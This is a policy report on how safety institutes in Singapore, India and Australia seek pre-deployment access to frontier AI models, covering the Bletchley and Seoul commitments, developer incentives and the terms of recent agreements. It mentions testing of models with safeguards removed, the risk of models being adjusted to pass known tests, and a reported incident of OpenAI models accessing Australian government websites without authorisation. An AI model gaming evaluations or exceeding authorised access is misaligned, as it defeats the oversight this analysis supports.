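# Pre-deployment access to AI models for safety institutes that cannot compel it

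## What pre-deployment access is, and which institutes depend on consent

Pre-deployment access is permission to test an AI model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. Those who ask for it are often safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. The institutes most want to test frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A handful of companies, most of them American, build these models.

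Britain launched its safety institute in November 2023, and other governments, including those of Singapore and Australia, have followed. In most of these countries the institute has no legal power to make a developer hand over an unreleased model. It has to ask, and the developer can refuse. Britain has obtained the most access this way. Access is harder to get for Singapore, India and Australia, because none of the leading frontier developers has its headquarters there.

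### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, code and images, which gives the model most of its knowledge and raw ability. Further training turns the model into a product that follows instructions, uses software tools and refuses certain requests. The developer saves many versions, tests them in-house and builds filters that screen what users type and what the model writes back, then picks one version to release. The process can take weeks or months, and an outside tester can begin testing at several points.

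Early testing gives the developer time to act on the results. If testers find that an early version gives real help with a cyberattack, the developer can still retrain the model or strengthen the filters. But the public will never use that version, and later training can add abilities as well as remove them, so a reassuring result may not hold for the released product.

A near-final version is more representative of the product. Its abilities are mostly settled, though the developer is still adjusting refusals and filters and can still fix problems found in a few weeks of testing.

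Testers may instead get the final version a few days before launch. They can then test exactly what customers will get, but they have little time. There may not be time for tests that need human experts, or for long runs in which the model works on its own. If the testers find a serious problem, the developer has to choose between postponing the launch and going ahead despite it. Knowing that an institute "had early access" is therefore of little use without knowing which version it had and for how many days.

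The word "release" is also ambiguous, because a developer may open a model to selected customers first and to everyone later. A government that gets access along with the selected customers gets the model before the public, but it does not have pre-deployment access in the strict sense, because the model is already in use.

### Four things that pass for access

Officials and companies use the word "access" for quite different arrangements. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

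The institute may get *use of the model*, or black-box access, in which its staff send in questions and read the answers, much as a customer would. If the model refuses, the testers learn something about its safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests) but much less about what information it could provide. A determined attacker might get past the refusal, and the testers cannot tell what the model would then reveal unless they get past it themselves.

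*Use with safeguards switched off* removes that obstacle. The developer turns off the filters, or supplies a version that it never trained to refuse, and the testers can measure the ability underneath. Developers have reason to be careful with such a version, because anyone who stole it would have the dangerous ability without the protection. (How much the depth of access alters test results is a matter for experiments, and some exist.)

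*Information about the model* could cover its training data, the design of its filters or the developer's records of earlier failures. An institute can hold much of this without any access to the model itself. The information helps testers decide where to look, and it can explain an odd result.

The most limited arrangement is *a briefing on the developer's own results*, in which company staff tell officials what the company tested and found. Officials can ask questions, but they cannot repeat the tests or run ones the company left out. Briefings were the normal practice until late 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment think tank (2024).

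### Consent and compulsion

Compulsory powers are legal authority to require access to a model, or information about it, and to penalize refusal. The clearest example is the European Union's AI Office, which acts as the EU's safety institute. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World*, it can review models, request information and measures from the companies that provide them, investigate infringements and apply sanctions. These powers come from a statute, the EU's AI Act, and the Carnegie Endowment contrasted the office with Britain's institute on this point.

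Voluntary access depends on the developer's consent, which the developer can withdraw without legal penalty. A willing company can give a foreign institute deeper access than a regulator would think to demand, and can give it sooner. But the company decides which model and version the institute gets, for how long, and whether it will get access again.

A government whose institute lacks compulsory powers may still have many other laws that cover AI. Privacy, consumer protection and online safety rules apply to AI products once people use them, and the regulators that enforce those rules can often investigate and punish companies. But these powers differ from a right to examine a model that nobody outside the company has used yet.

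### Bletchley and Seoul

The first international arrangement for government testing came out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. On 2 November 2023, the summit's second day, a smaller group met to discuss testing, and Britain, as chair, published the outcome as *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments taking part were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain, along with the European Union. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed that frontier models should be tested for dangerous capabilities before and after deployment, and that governments had a role in ensuring that outsiders did some of this testing. The UK government presented the agreement as a move away from leaving the safety of these models to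 the companies alone.

India is not on the list of countries for the testing session. It did attend the summit, according to a 2024 Carnegie Endowment essay on a possible Indian institute, and every country attending agreed to the general Bletchley Declaration on the first day.

Singapore and Australia gained less than their place on the list suggests. The governments accepted a role in external testing of "frontier AI models developed within their countries", under their own laws. That puts a developer's home state, the country whose law and government it answers to, in charge, and for most frontier developers that is the United States. Other governments can collaborate "as appropriate", if they have aligned interests and relevant capabilities. The participants planned to share test results, when safe and appropriate, with countries where a model will only be on sale. On a plain reading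 that would include India, although India had no part in the text. The participants also left intact each government's responsibility to protect its own citizens from models deployed on its territory, so no government at Bletchley gave up the option of passing a law.

All of this is a chair's record of shared intentions, with no deadline for handing over a model and no penalty for withholding one. That weakness showed within six months. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before deployment. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give Britain's institute the agreed access. This second-hand report describes only a single moment. The institute had tested five models by August, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but that count covers testing in general and doesn't show how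 many models it tested before deployment.

At the next summit, in Seoul, 16 firms agreed to a set of commitments, which the UK government published on 21 May 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More organisations had joined by February 2025. These commitments were also voluntary. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory ones, given the trouble over early access, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

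On the same day, governments separately promised to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) explicitly took up the Bletchley testing arrangement. The participants were the same ten countries and the European Union, again without India.

By then the number of institutes was growing. The United States set up its own within the National Institute of Standards and Technology and has since renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Later in 2024 several governments formed a network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Australia was a founding member but did not have an institute until a year later.

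### Singapore, India and Australia

On 22 May 2024 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's state agency for the digital economy, made the existing Digital Trust Centre the country's safety institute, according to *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024), an announcement by the centre's host, Nanyang Technological University. The centre had opened in 2022 with a grant of 50 million Singapore dollars to research privacy and trust technologies. IMDA handles policy and foreign partners while the centre leads the technical work, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*. Much of that work concerns how models behave in languages other than English and how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, leak data. The institute has run tests with its counterparts in Japan, Canada and South Korea. IMDA's *About Trust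 Technologies* describes the institute's task as research and "science-based input" to the agency's work on AI governance. IMDA is a statutory board, a public body that exists under its own act of parliament, but neither official page mentions a power for the institute to demand a model or information about one. It is reasonable to conclude that Singapore depends on consent, though silence in an official description is weaker evidence than an express denial.

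India's electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the country's institute on 30 January 2025. It has a hub-and-spoke design, in which universities, research bodies and private partners join a central hub and take on projects, according to the government Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025). The institute belongs to the "Safe and Trusted" part of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. That part has 204.6 million rupees of the mission's five-year budget of 103.7 billion, or about 0.2 per cent, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). In December 2024 a member of parliament, Derek O'Brien, asked whether the government saw the planned institute as an adviser and not a regulator. The written reply,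 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), describes the IndiaAI Mission at length but does not answer his question. Participants in a discussion of the institute's design agreed that it should not have regulatory powers, according to Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute*. The official *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) give the institute the role of technical validation and safety research. Sector regulators are responsible for enforcement, according to the government's summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), and the drafting committee advised against mandatory approvals and licences unless they prove necessary. None of these official texts grants the institute compulsory powers, though none explicitly rules them out.

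Australia was the last of the three, announcing its institute on 25 November 2025, two years after it joined the Bletchley testing arrangement. In a February 2026 brief, officials told the assistant minister that the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and "has no statutory powers", although ministers Ayres and Charlton had promised the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law" in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. The brief has since been released under freedom of information law and appears in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026). The institute is a branch of that department, with four teams and 29.8 million Australian dollars over four years, and officials expected it to be operating from April 2026. By June it was taking part in joint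 tests through the international network and working with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding, according to Australia's AI Safety Institute's *About us*. Such memorandums set out how the parties intend to cooperate and are not normally legally binding.

An institute in this position can seek a direct agreement with a developer, as Britain did and as Australia has begun to do. It can also work through another country's institute or the international network to get results, methods or a share in a joint test. If it can't get an unreleased model either way, it can test after release. It can then buy access like any other customer or, if the model is open-weight, download the trained parameters and run them on its own machines. This requires no special arrangement with the developer, but by then the public has the model too.

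## Why a developer would let a foreign institute test, or refuse

A developer that can refuse an institute without penalty will weigh the benefits of a test against its drawbacks. It has its own testers, and several American developers also work with CAISI, so a foreign institute has to offer something more.

### What a developer gains

Governments know things that companies can't easily find out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier that flags conversations suggesting nuclear misuse, and now runs it on real Claude traffic. Few people outside a weapons agency could judge which answers are dangerous, and those who can may not be free to explain why.

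Developers also benefit from ordinary security testing. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Britain's institute sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. CAISI found two previously unknown security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a finding that led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of patching a single fault. In March 2025, the director of Britain's institute said developers share unreleased models because they want to know what dangers are in their software (Hersey, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*, 2025). The companies and the director all have an interest in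 the arrangement looking good, but the fixes are a clear benefit. These examples don't show what testing by a third or fourth government would add.

Outside testing can also help sell a product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that customers struggle to tell a careful developer from one that merely claims to be careful. An independent check lets the careful developer stand out, especially when it bids for work from governments and regulated industries, and gives insurers a basis for pricing policies. Brundage and colleagues mainly have in mind private auditors, who would publish at least a summary of their conclusions. Britain's institute often keeps its results confidential, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), so customers have much less information to judge by. Still, a ministry in Singapore or Canberra would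 probably put more weight on a test by its own government than on one in London.

A developer may also allow a test to earn a government's goodwill. OpenAI seeks partnerships with foreign governments through a programme called OpenAI for Countries. A company that wants a public contract, or land and power for data centres, as some do in Australia, has reason to help the officials who ask for a test. But TIME noted that the British government also had an incentive not to antagonise AI companies, because ministers were counting on the industry for growth and the companies could expand or withdraw.

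The hope of avoiding regulation is the hardest motive to document, since a company gains nothing by admitting to it. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) raises the concern that voluntary ties between institutes and industry may reduce support for effective regulation, which some developers would welcome. Others want a particular kind of regulation. OpenAI, for example, has called for a single national safety regime in the United States, with the federal government leading the tests of the most advanced systems. That proposal concerns American states, not foreign institutes, but a company that wants to deal with one authority at home is unlikely to want to deal with many more abroad.

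### What a developer risks

A developer may refuse access because it fears a leak. Its most valuable asset is the model's weights, the trained parameters, because anyone who copied them could run the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists much else that a company has reason to hide, including the model's internal design, its training methods, the details of its safeguards, any version without those safeguards, and the training data, which could expose the company to copyright claims. Even limited access can reveal some of this. For example, a skilled tester can work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word.

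In 2023, Britain asked AI companies for their models' weights. The companies wouldn't consider it, TIME reported, and one objection was that giving the weights to one government would invite requests from many others, democratic or not. That objection is especially bad for countries that ask later. Even if an Australian laboratory were as secure as a British one, a developer could still refuse it because of who would ask next.

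Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that someone who examines several companies' models may unintentionally pass on what they have learned. One remedy is a cooling-off period before a tester can join a competitor. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) compare this to the one-year limit on certain senior US bank examiners taking paid work from banks they have supervised. Such a rule may make hiring harder for a small institute that recruits from industry.

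Close cooperation takes staff time. OpenAI met Britain's institute about once a week from May to August 2025 and built special configurations for its tests, and Anthropic was in daily contact with its government testers during critical phases. The same engineers would struggle to do this for ten governments.

Testing can also delay a launch. In early 2024 companies urged Britain's institute to work faster, and people close to the companies pointed out that no law required them to change or delay a release because of its tests, according to a Financial Times report relayed by China Daily. Testers still had little time in 2025, when Britain's institute got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues. Institutes that test at the same time need not lengthen the delay, but any of them could find a problem in the last few days before launch.

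A finding can hurt the company that allowed the test. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that voluntary scrutiny can expose well-intentioned developers to reputational and legal risks while shielding those that stay out. They cite Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If the institute is foreign, the developer also has to consider foreign courts and freedom of information laws.

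Finally, developers dislike repeating tests for different governments, and they care most about their home government. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico in April 2024 that companies couldn't be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction", and that Meta's principal relationship was with the American institute. OpenAI likewise says that working closely with the US government best advances what it calls democratic AI, though it also seeks partners abroad. The home government can pass laws that bind the whole company, so its wishes can override every other consideration. In 2026 Britain temporarily lost its early access because of a US request to withhold models.

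### What one more tester adds

Some invented numbers show how strong the objection to duplicate tests is. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw that any competent tester has a 60 per cent chance of finding. The probability that two testers both miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so at least one finds it 84 per cent of the time.

| Number of testers | Chance that at least one finds the flaw | Gain from the last tester added |
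|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60 points |
| 2 | 84% | 24 points |
| 3 | 93.6% | 9.6 points |
| 4 | 97.4% | 3.8 points |

If the developer's own staff, CAISI and Britain's institute have already tested the model, Singapore's institute is the fourth tester and adds less than four points, although it is as good as the others. It still needs about as much of the developer's time as each earlier institute did, and it is one more place from which something could leak.

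Now suppose that the flaw appears only in Tamil, an official language of Singapore and the main language of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The first tester works mostly in English and has a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw. Adding another tester of the same kind would raise the chance of detection to just under 10 per cent. Adding a Tamil-speaking tester with a 60 per cent chance of finding it would raise detection by 57 points, to 62 per cent, because the probability that both testers miss it is 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38.

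These sums treat the testers as independent, meaning that one tester's failure to find an existing flaw doesn't change the chance that the next will fail. Real testers often use the same public tests and look for the same known problems. If two of them run identical tests, the second adds nothing and detection stays at 60 per cent. In a milder case, half of all flaws are easy to find, with each tester having a 90 per cent chance of catching one, and half are hard, with a 30 per cent chance. The average is still 60 per cent, but two testers now have a 75 per cent chance of finding a flaw instead of 84, and three have about 83 per cent instead of 94, because the flaws that the first tester missed are mostly ones that the others find hard too. Brundage and colleagues value outside testers partly as a guard against groupthink within a company, and that protection is weaker if the outsiders all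 think alike.

An institute is therefore more likely to get access by offering something Britain's does not than by doing the same work slightly better. Singapore's work on languages is a sensible bet for this reason, and India could do such work on a larger scale. But a developer that wants Tamil-speaking testers can hire them itself, on its own terms, so an institute has to bring something that a contractor lacks, such as classified material, knowledge of local crime or a result that its own government will believe.

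The developer may also undervalue the Tamil test. A flaw in Tamil harms people who speak Tamil, and the company bears only part of that harm, perhaps very little if those users bring in little revenue. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes a similar problem with access decisions in general, which companies may lack the incentive to make responsibly when that conflicts with their duties to shareholders. Limits on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use, might fall hardest on people who rely on languages the model handles poorly.

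### Whether consent makes testers franker or more timid

Once a developer agrees to a test, there is still a dispute about whether its consent makes the test better or worse.

The first argument for consent is that a willing company can give testers deep access. OpenAI gave Britain's institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with certain guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could probe others separately. Anthropic supplied models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, and documents on known weaknesses. Britain's institute confirmed in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

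People may also be franker when nobody is forcing them to cooperate. An engineer who trusts the testers can mention a suspicion that lawyers would cut from a formal reply. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who wrote, after an early outside audit, that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known how the audit worked. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) calls a collaborative relationship vital even for regulators, because they have less expertise and information than the companies they oversee. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a badly drafted legal duty could put the models' security at risk.

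All this shows that voluntary access can go deep, but not that compulsory access would be shallower. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe how, when the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, the bank has to provide secure offices and the inspectors get read-only access to relevant systems.

The case against relying on consent is that an institute will want to test the next model too, so it has reason to avoid upsetting the developer. Bucknall and colleagues write that evaluators have "minimal bargaining power" under voluntary agreements. Britain's decision to back down over access to model weights fits this account. According to TIME, officials came to believe that staying on good terms with the companies was far better than antagonising them and risking access. They had also concluded that a chat interface was enough for the tests they wanted, so backing down may not have limited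 their testing much at the time. In return, Britain got a promise that the companies would not log its tests. Without such a promise, a company could study the tests and adjust its model to pass them. But a tester working on the developer's computers has to take the promise largely on trust.

Brundage and colleagues draw a warning from the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, which they link to auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. A publicly funded institute doesn't depend on a developer's fees, but its need for access can have much the same effect, because an institute that loses access has little to show its ministers. Even if the developer makes no threat, officials may leave an awkward request out of a draft agreement, or a criticism out of a summary, because they expect to ask for access again in six months.

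Dependence on a developer for access is more likely to distort what an institute publishes than what it finds. Brundage and colleagues cite penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to attack its own computer systems, as proof that testers can be adversarial and still get on with the client. But that client is paying to learn about its weaknesses in private. An institute may be just as ruthless in its reports to a developer and still go easy on it in public.

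If developers are more candid when testing is voluntary, they would likely give deeper access with each round and fix what the testers find before launch. An institute would also be able to publish an unwelcome result and still get the next model. If testers become timid because they depend on developers for access, the public would likely learn of most findings from the developers' own announcements. The institute's reports would leave out company names or the worst results, and after a blunt report it would get less time with the next model or shallower access to it.

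Deeper access over time is weak evidence for either view, because a developer would also reward a discreet tester with deeper access. Comparing what the same institute writes about models it needs permission to test and models it can download would provide better evidence. A timid institute would be harsher on the models it can download, although some of those may deserve it, since users can strip out their safeguards. If the US government objects, an institute could lose access to every American model at once, however friendly or critical it has been.

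## What the agreements between developers and governments say

An institute that can't compel a developer to provide access can still ask for a written promise. Between April and October 2026, the governments of Australia and Singapore reached at least seven agreements with Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. Most of these mention AI safety, but neither the published texts nor the public accounts of the unpublished ones contain a promise to hand over a model before release. Some of the same companies have made that promise to the US government, also under voluntary arrangements.

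### What a useful promise would contain

A promise of pre-deployment access is only useful if both sides can tell whether the developer has kept it. Suppose a company signed a memorandum with no legal force, in which it agreed to give an institute the version it meant to release, with and without safeguards, at least 20 working days before launch. It also agreed to let the institute publish a summary after launch. Officials would know the day the company was late and could complain to the company, to their minister or in public, even though the institute couldn't sue.

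Most agreements are much vaguer, and small differences in wording matter. A company that agrees to exchange evaluation methods can comply by sending staff to explain how it tests for biological risks, without giving anyone access to a model. If it agrees to explore a framework for access, it can do so for a year and then decide against it. A promise of joint evaluations comes closer to guaranteeing pre-deployment access, because it requires a model to evaluate. However, customers may already have been using that model for six months, and the company could run the test on its own machines and show the institute only the scores.

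### The American agreements

The US institute, now CAISI, signed memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement by the institute's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The announcement doesn't define "major" or specify how many days before release the institute should get a model, so a company might argue that a smaller model isn't covered or that a late delivery is acceptable.

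The memorandums are not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that it was "important that this happens at the national level". Jackson read this as a dig at a Californian bill that, unlike the memorandum, would have carried penalties. If she is right, the agreement appealed to OpenAI partly as an alternative to compulsory rules.

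On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It will evaluate their models before release and can assess them afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other government agencies can take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. The total seems to include tests of released models too, but NIST doesn't say how many there were of each.

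The new agreements build on earlier voluntary ones, and the parties renegotiated terms to suit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). NIST's two announcements are summaries by one of the parties. They leave out what CAISI may publish and how either side can withdraw, though the agreements may cover both.

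### Australia's memorandums

Australia published its agreements with Anthropic and Microsoft in full. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the Anthropic agreement on 1 April 2026. The main safety clause of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety institutions, including Australia's, to build a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. Another clause commits Anthropic to explore working with Australian universities, including on safety research. The rest of the document covers the economy, energy, data centres, start-ups and the public service.

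No clause in the document covers testing a model, before or after release, so there is nothing on safeguards, what the institute may publish or how long it would have a model. The word "access" appears once, where Anthropic says it intends to help local industry and researchers through access to its infrastructure. The document has no exit clause, but neither side needs one because both declare that it isn't meant to have legal effect. They also decline to commit to any future arrangement.

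Anthropic's announcement described the deal more generously than the memorandum does. The company said it would share findings on the capabilities and risks of new models and take part in "joint safety and security evaluations". It added that this mirrored its arrangements with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, and mentioned early access when describing those arrangements. Anthropic didn't say that Australia would get early access too, though a reader could easily conclude that it would. A summary by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources stays closer to the signed text, mentioning technical exchanges and work on emerging risks but not evaluations. If Anthropic later refused to take part in a joint evaluation, Australian officials could cite its announcement, but they would find much less to cite in the memorandum.

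Microsoft's agreement followed on 23 April and is more specific about safety. Under the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026), the company will hold exchanges with the institute on methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities. It also intends to work with the institute on how people relate to chatbots, including emotional dependency and overreliance. The exchanges on evaluation could help a new institute a good deal, since it could learn how a large company looks for dangerous capabilities instead of inventing every method itself. But Microsoft doesn't commit to supplying a model on which the institute could try those methods.

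The firmest wording in Microsoft's agreement concerns data centres. The company "supports and commits to meeting" the government's expectations for them, whereas on frontier safety research the two sides only "intend to cooperate". Anthropic's memorandum has a similar imbalance, with a commitment that the company "will align" its Australian operations with the same expectations. None of these terms is enforceable, but the difference in wording suggests that the government pressed harder on data centres, or that the companies found those commitments easier to make.

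Ministers were due to meet Microsoft's chief executive on the day of the signing, and officials told them to expect an investment of about 10 to 20 billion Australian dollars, according to briefing papers that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom of information law. The officials also wrote that Microsoft was interested in a partnership with the Australian institute, like its arrangement in Britain. They expected the memorandum to work like a "head agreement", a general agreement whose details departments negotiate later, so an access agreement could still follow.

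The same release includes the draft that officials cleared two days before the signing. Its safety clauses match the final ones, so no promise of access was removed in those two days. But the department redacted much of its advice, and Australia may have asked for more access earlier.

Amodei signed for Anthropic itself, but Australia's agreement with Microsoft is with the company's Australian subsidiary. Under the agreement, the subsidiary "may" work with its American parent "where appropriate". An Australian official who wanted an unreleased Microsoft model would probably need the consent of the parent, which did not sign the agreement.

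Australia's later agreements with developers concern subjects other than model testing. On 9 June Microsoft and the home affairs minister signed a second memorandum, on cyber security and critical infrastructure. IDM's *Canberra And Microsoft Align on Digital Resilience* lists five areas of cooperation, and model testing isn't one of them. The memorandum between the state of South Australia and OpenAI is about adopting AI and training workers, according to techAU's *South Australia just inked a historic AI deal with OpenAI*.

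OpenAI apologised in September 2026 after its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June. It promised the national government that it would set up a task force with independent Australian experts, and offered money and technical help for cyber defence, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. The task force will focus on notifying the government sooner and coordinating with it. That would help officials learn about an incident but wouldn't let them test the next model before launch.

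A month earlier, Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, had urged Australia to negotiate stronger agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Britain already had a memorandum with each company. Merchant describes Australia's memorandum with Anthropic as its first with an AI lab and mentions none with the other two. She considers the British agreements stronger because each company commits to deploying AI inside government. She wants Australia to get the same models as American users, without delay, including on classified government systems. These terms mostly concern Australia as a customer, and an institute could get all of them without getting access to new models before release.

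### Singapore's agreements

Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information signed a memorandum with OpenAI in May 2026 and announced a broader partnership with Google at the same event. OpenAI committed more than 300 million Singapore dollars, according to IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026). The memorandum's three pillars are applied AI, worker training, and wider use of AI by citizens, businesses and government, and safety testing is not among them.

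The Google partnership includes safety work. Google will develop benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, with IMDA and the industry consortium MLCommons, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Google expand partnership on frontier AI deployment*. The benchmarks will cover several languages, and images or sound as well as text. Since August 2025, Google and Singaporean agencies have also run a joint test environment for agents that operate a computer, and Google has written a white paper on the findings. This work gives Singapore better tests and more experienced testers. Neither account of the partnership mentions unreleased Google models.

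IMDA's memorandum with Microsoft, signed on 12 June, deals more directly with access. One of its three areas is a policy framework for "trusted access" to frontier models, according to TechNode Global. IMDA, the Singapore institute and Microsoft will explore how governments and infrastructure operators could get access to such models, including for safety and security testing. They also plan a joint white paper on what agencies and operators need and what model suppliers must consider. For example, the paper might explain why a power company needs access to a model that finds software flaws before criminals get access to it, and which security checks a developer should require first.

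TechNode Global gives no publication date for the paper. Agreed terms could help small governments, which would no longer have to negotiate everything from scratch with each company. But a white paper can only recommend terms, and each developer would still decide whether to accept them and for which models.

Microsoft is a slightly odd partner for this work, since it isn't one of the leading frontier developers. IMDA's answer was that Microsoft has its own models and offers many others through its cloud service, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). Microsoft can promise early access to its own models but presumably not to the others, because selling a model after launch doesn't give it the right to show it to a government beforehand.

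IMDA also told Lee that earlier access would help "trusted partners" strengthen their defences. It pointed to Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company initially restricted it to selected firms. IMDA therefore seems to want early access for defenders as well as for testers, which is a different request. A bank that gets a restricted model can repair its systems before the model is more widely available, but it may learn little about the model's other dangers.

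Singapore's agreement with Anthropic came with the clearest public statement about access. The company and the ministry signed the memorandum, which covers safety, model evaluation, incident response and responsible adoption, on 13 October 2026 (CNA, *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*). The next day Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, told reporters that it covers testing and evaluation but gives Singapore no priority access to frontier models before their commercial release (The Business Times, *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*). He also said any organisation can apply to a programme to use the latest launched models to test its own cyber security (The Straits Times, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*).

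Without Sellitto's clarification, readers might have taken "testing and evaluation" as a promise of early access. The clarification also fit poorly with what his colleague Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the same launch. Mann said that nobody really knows what a new model can do when the company trains it, and that this makes work with safety institutes, including Singapore's, important. That is a good argument for giving an institute access before the release.

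Singapore had not secured a right to access Anthropic's unreleased models by mid-October, despite having a strong case for better terms. It had worked with Anthropic since 2023, including on tests in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, and the company had just trained local experts in evaluating models. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, had led a 30-billion-US-dollar investment round in Anthropic in February. In September, Singapore's prime minister had joined Australia's and 20 other leaders in calling for mandatory pre-deployment testing by evaluators with sufficient access, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Unusual language skills may make an institute more attractive to a developer, but Singapore's experience suggests that they aren't enough by themselves to secure access.

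### India's agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI's main partner in its India programme is a company. OpenAI (2026) launched OpenAI for India in Delhi on 18 February, beginning with the Tata Group, one of the country's largest businesses. The two will develop data centres, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity, and Tata plans to give ChatGPT to hundreds of thousands of employees. The programme also includes training and university licences. OpenAI's announcement names no government signatory and contains nothing on safety testing or the Indian institute. (India's talks over Mythos are a separate attempt to reach a restricted model.)

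OpenAI says the new data centres will let its most advanced models run inside India, including for government work. Anthropic has a similar aim in Singapore. Local computers can keep sensitive data in the country and make the service faster, but they do not affect when officials first see a model. An Indian ministry could run OpenAI's newest model in an Indian data centre and still get it on the same day as every other customer.

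### The terms side by side

The table compares the agreements that deal with frontier models or with AI adoption in general. "None" means the published text contains no such term. "Not stated" means the public accounts don't mention one, although the agreement may contain one.

| Parties and date | Models and timing | Depth of access | Right to publish | Legal force and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
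| US institute with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | Major new models, before and after release | Not stated | Not stated | Not legally binding; exit not stated |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Frontier models, before and after release | Safeguards often reduced or removed; classified testing possible | Not stated | Builds on voluntary agreements; exit not stated |
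| Australia with Anthropic, April 2026 | None; technical exchanges only | None | None | No legal effect; no exit clause |
| Australia with Microsoft's Australian subsidiary, April 2026 | None; exchanges on evaluation methods | None | None | No legal effect; no exit clause |
| Singapore with OpenAI, May 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Singapore with Google, May 2026 | Not stated; joint benchmarks and agent tests | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
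| Singapore's IMDA with Microsoft, June 2026 | To be explored in a framework for access | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Singapore with Anthropic, October 2026 | Testing and evaluation, but no priority access before release | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

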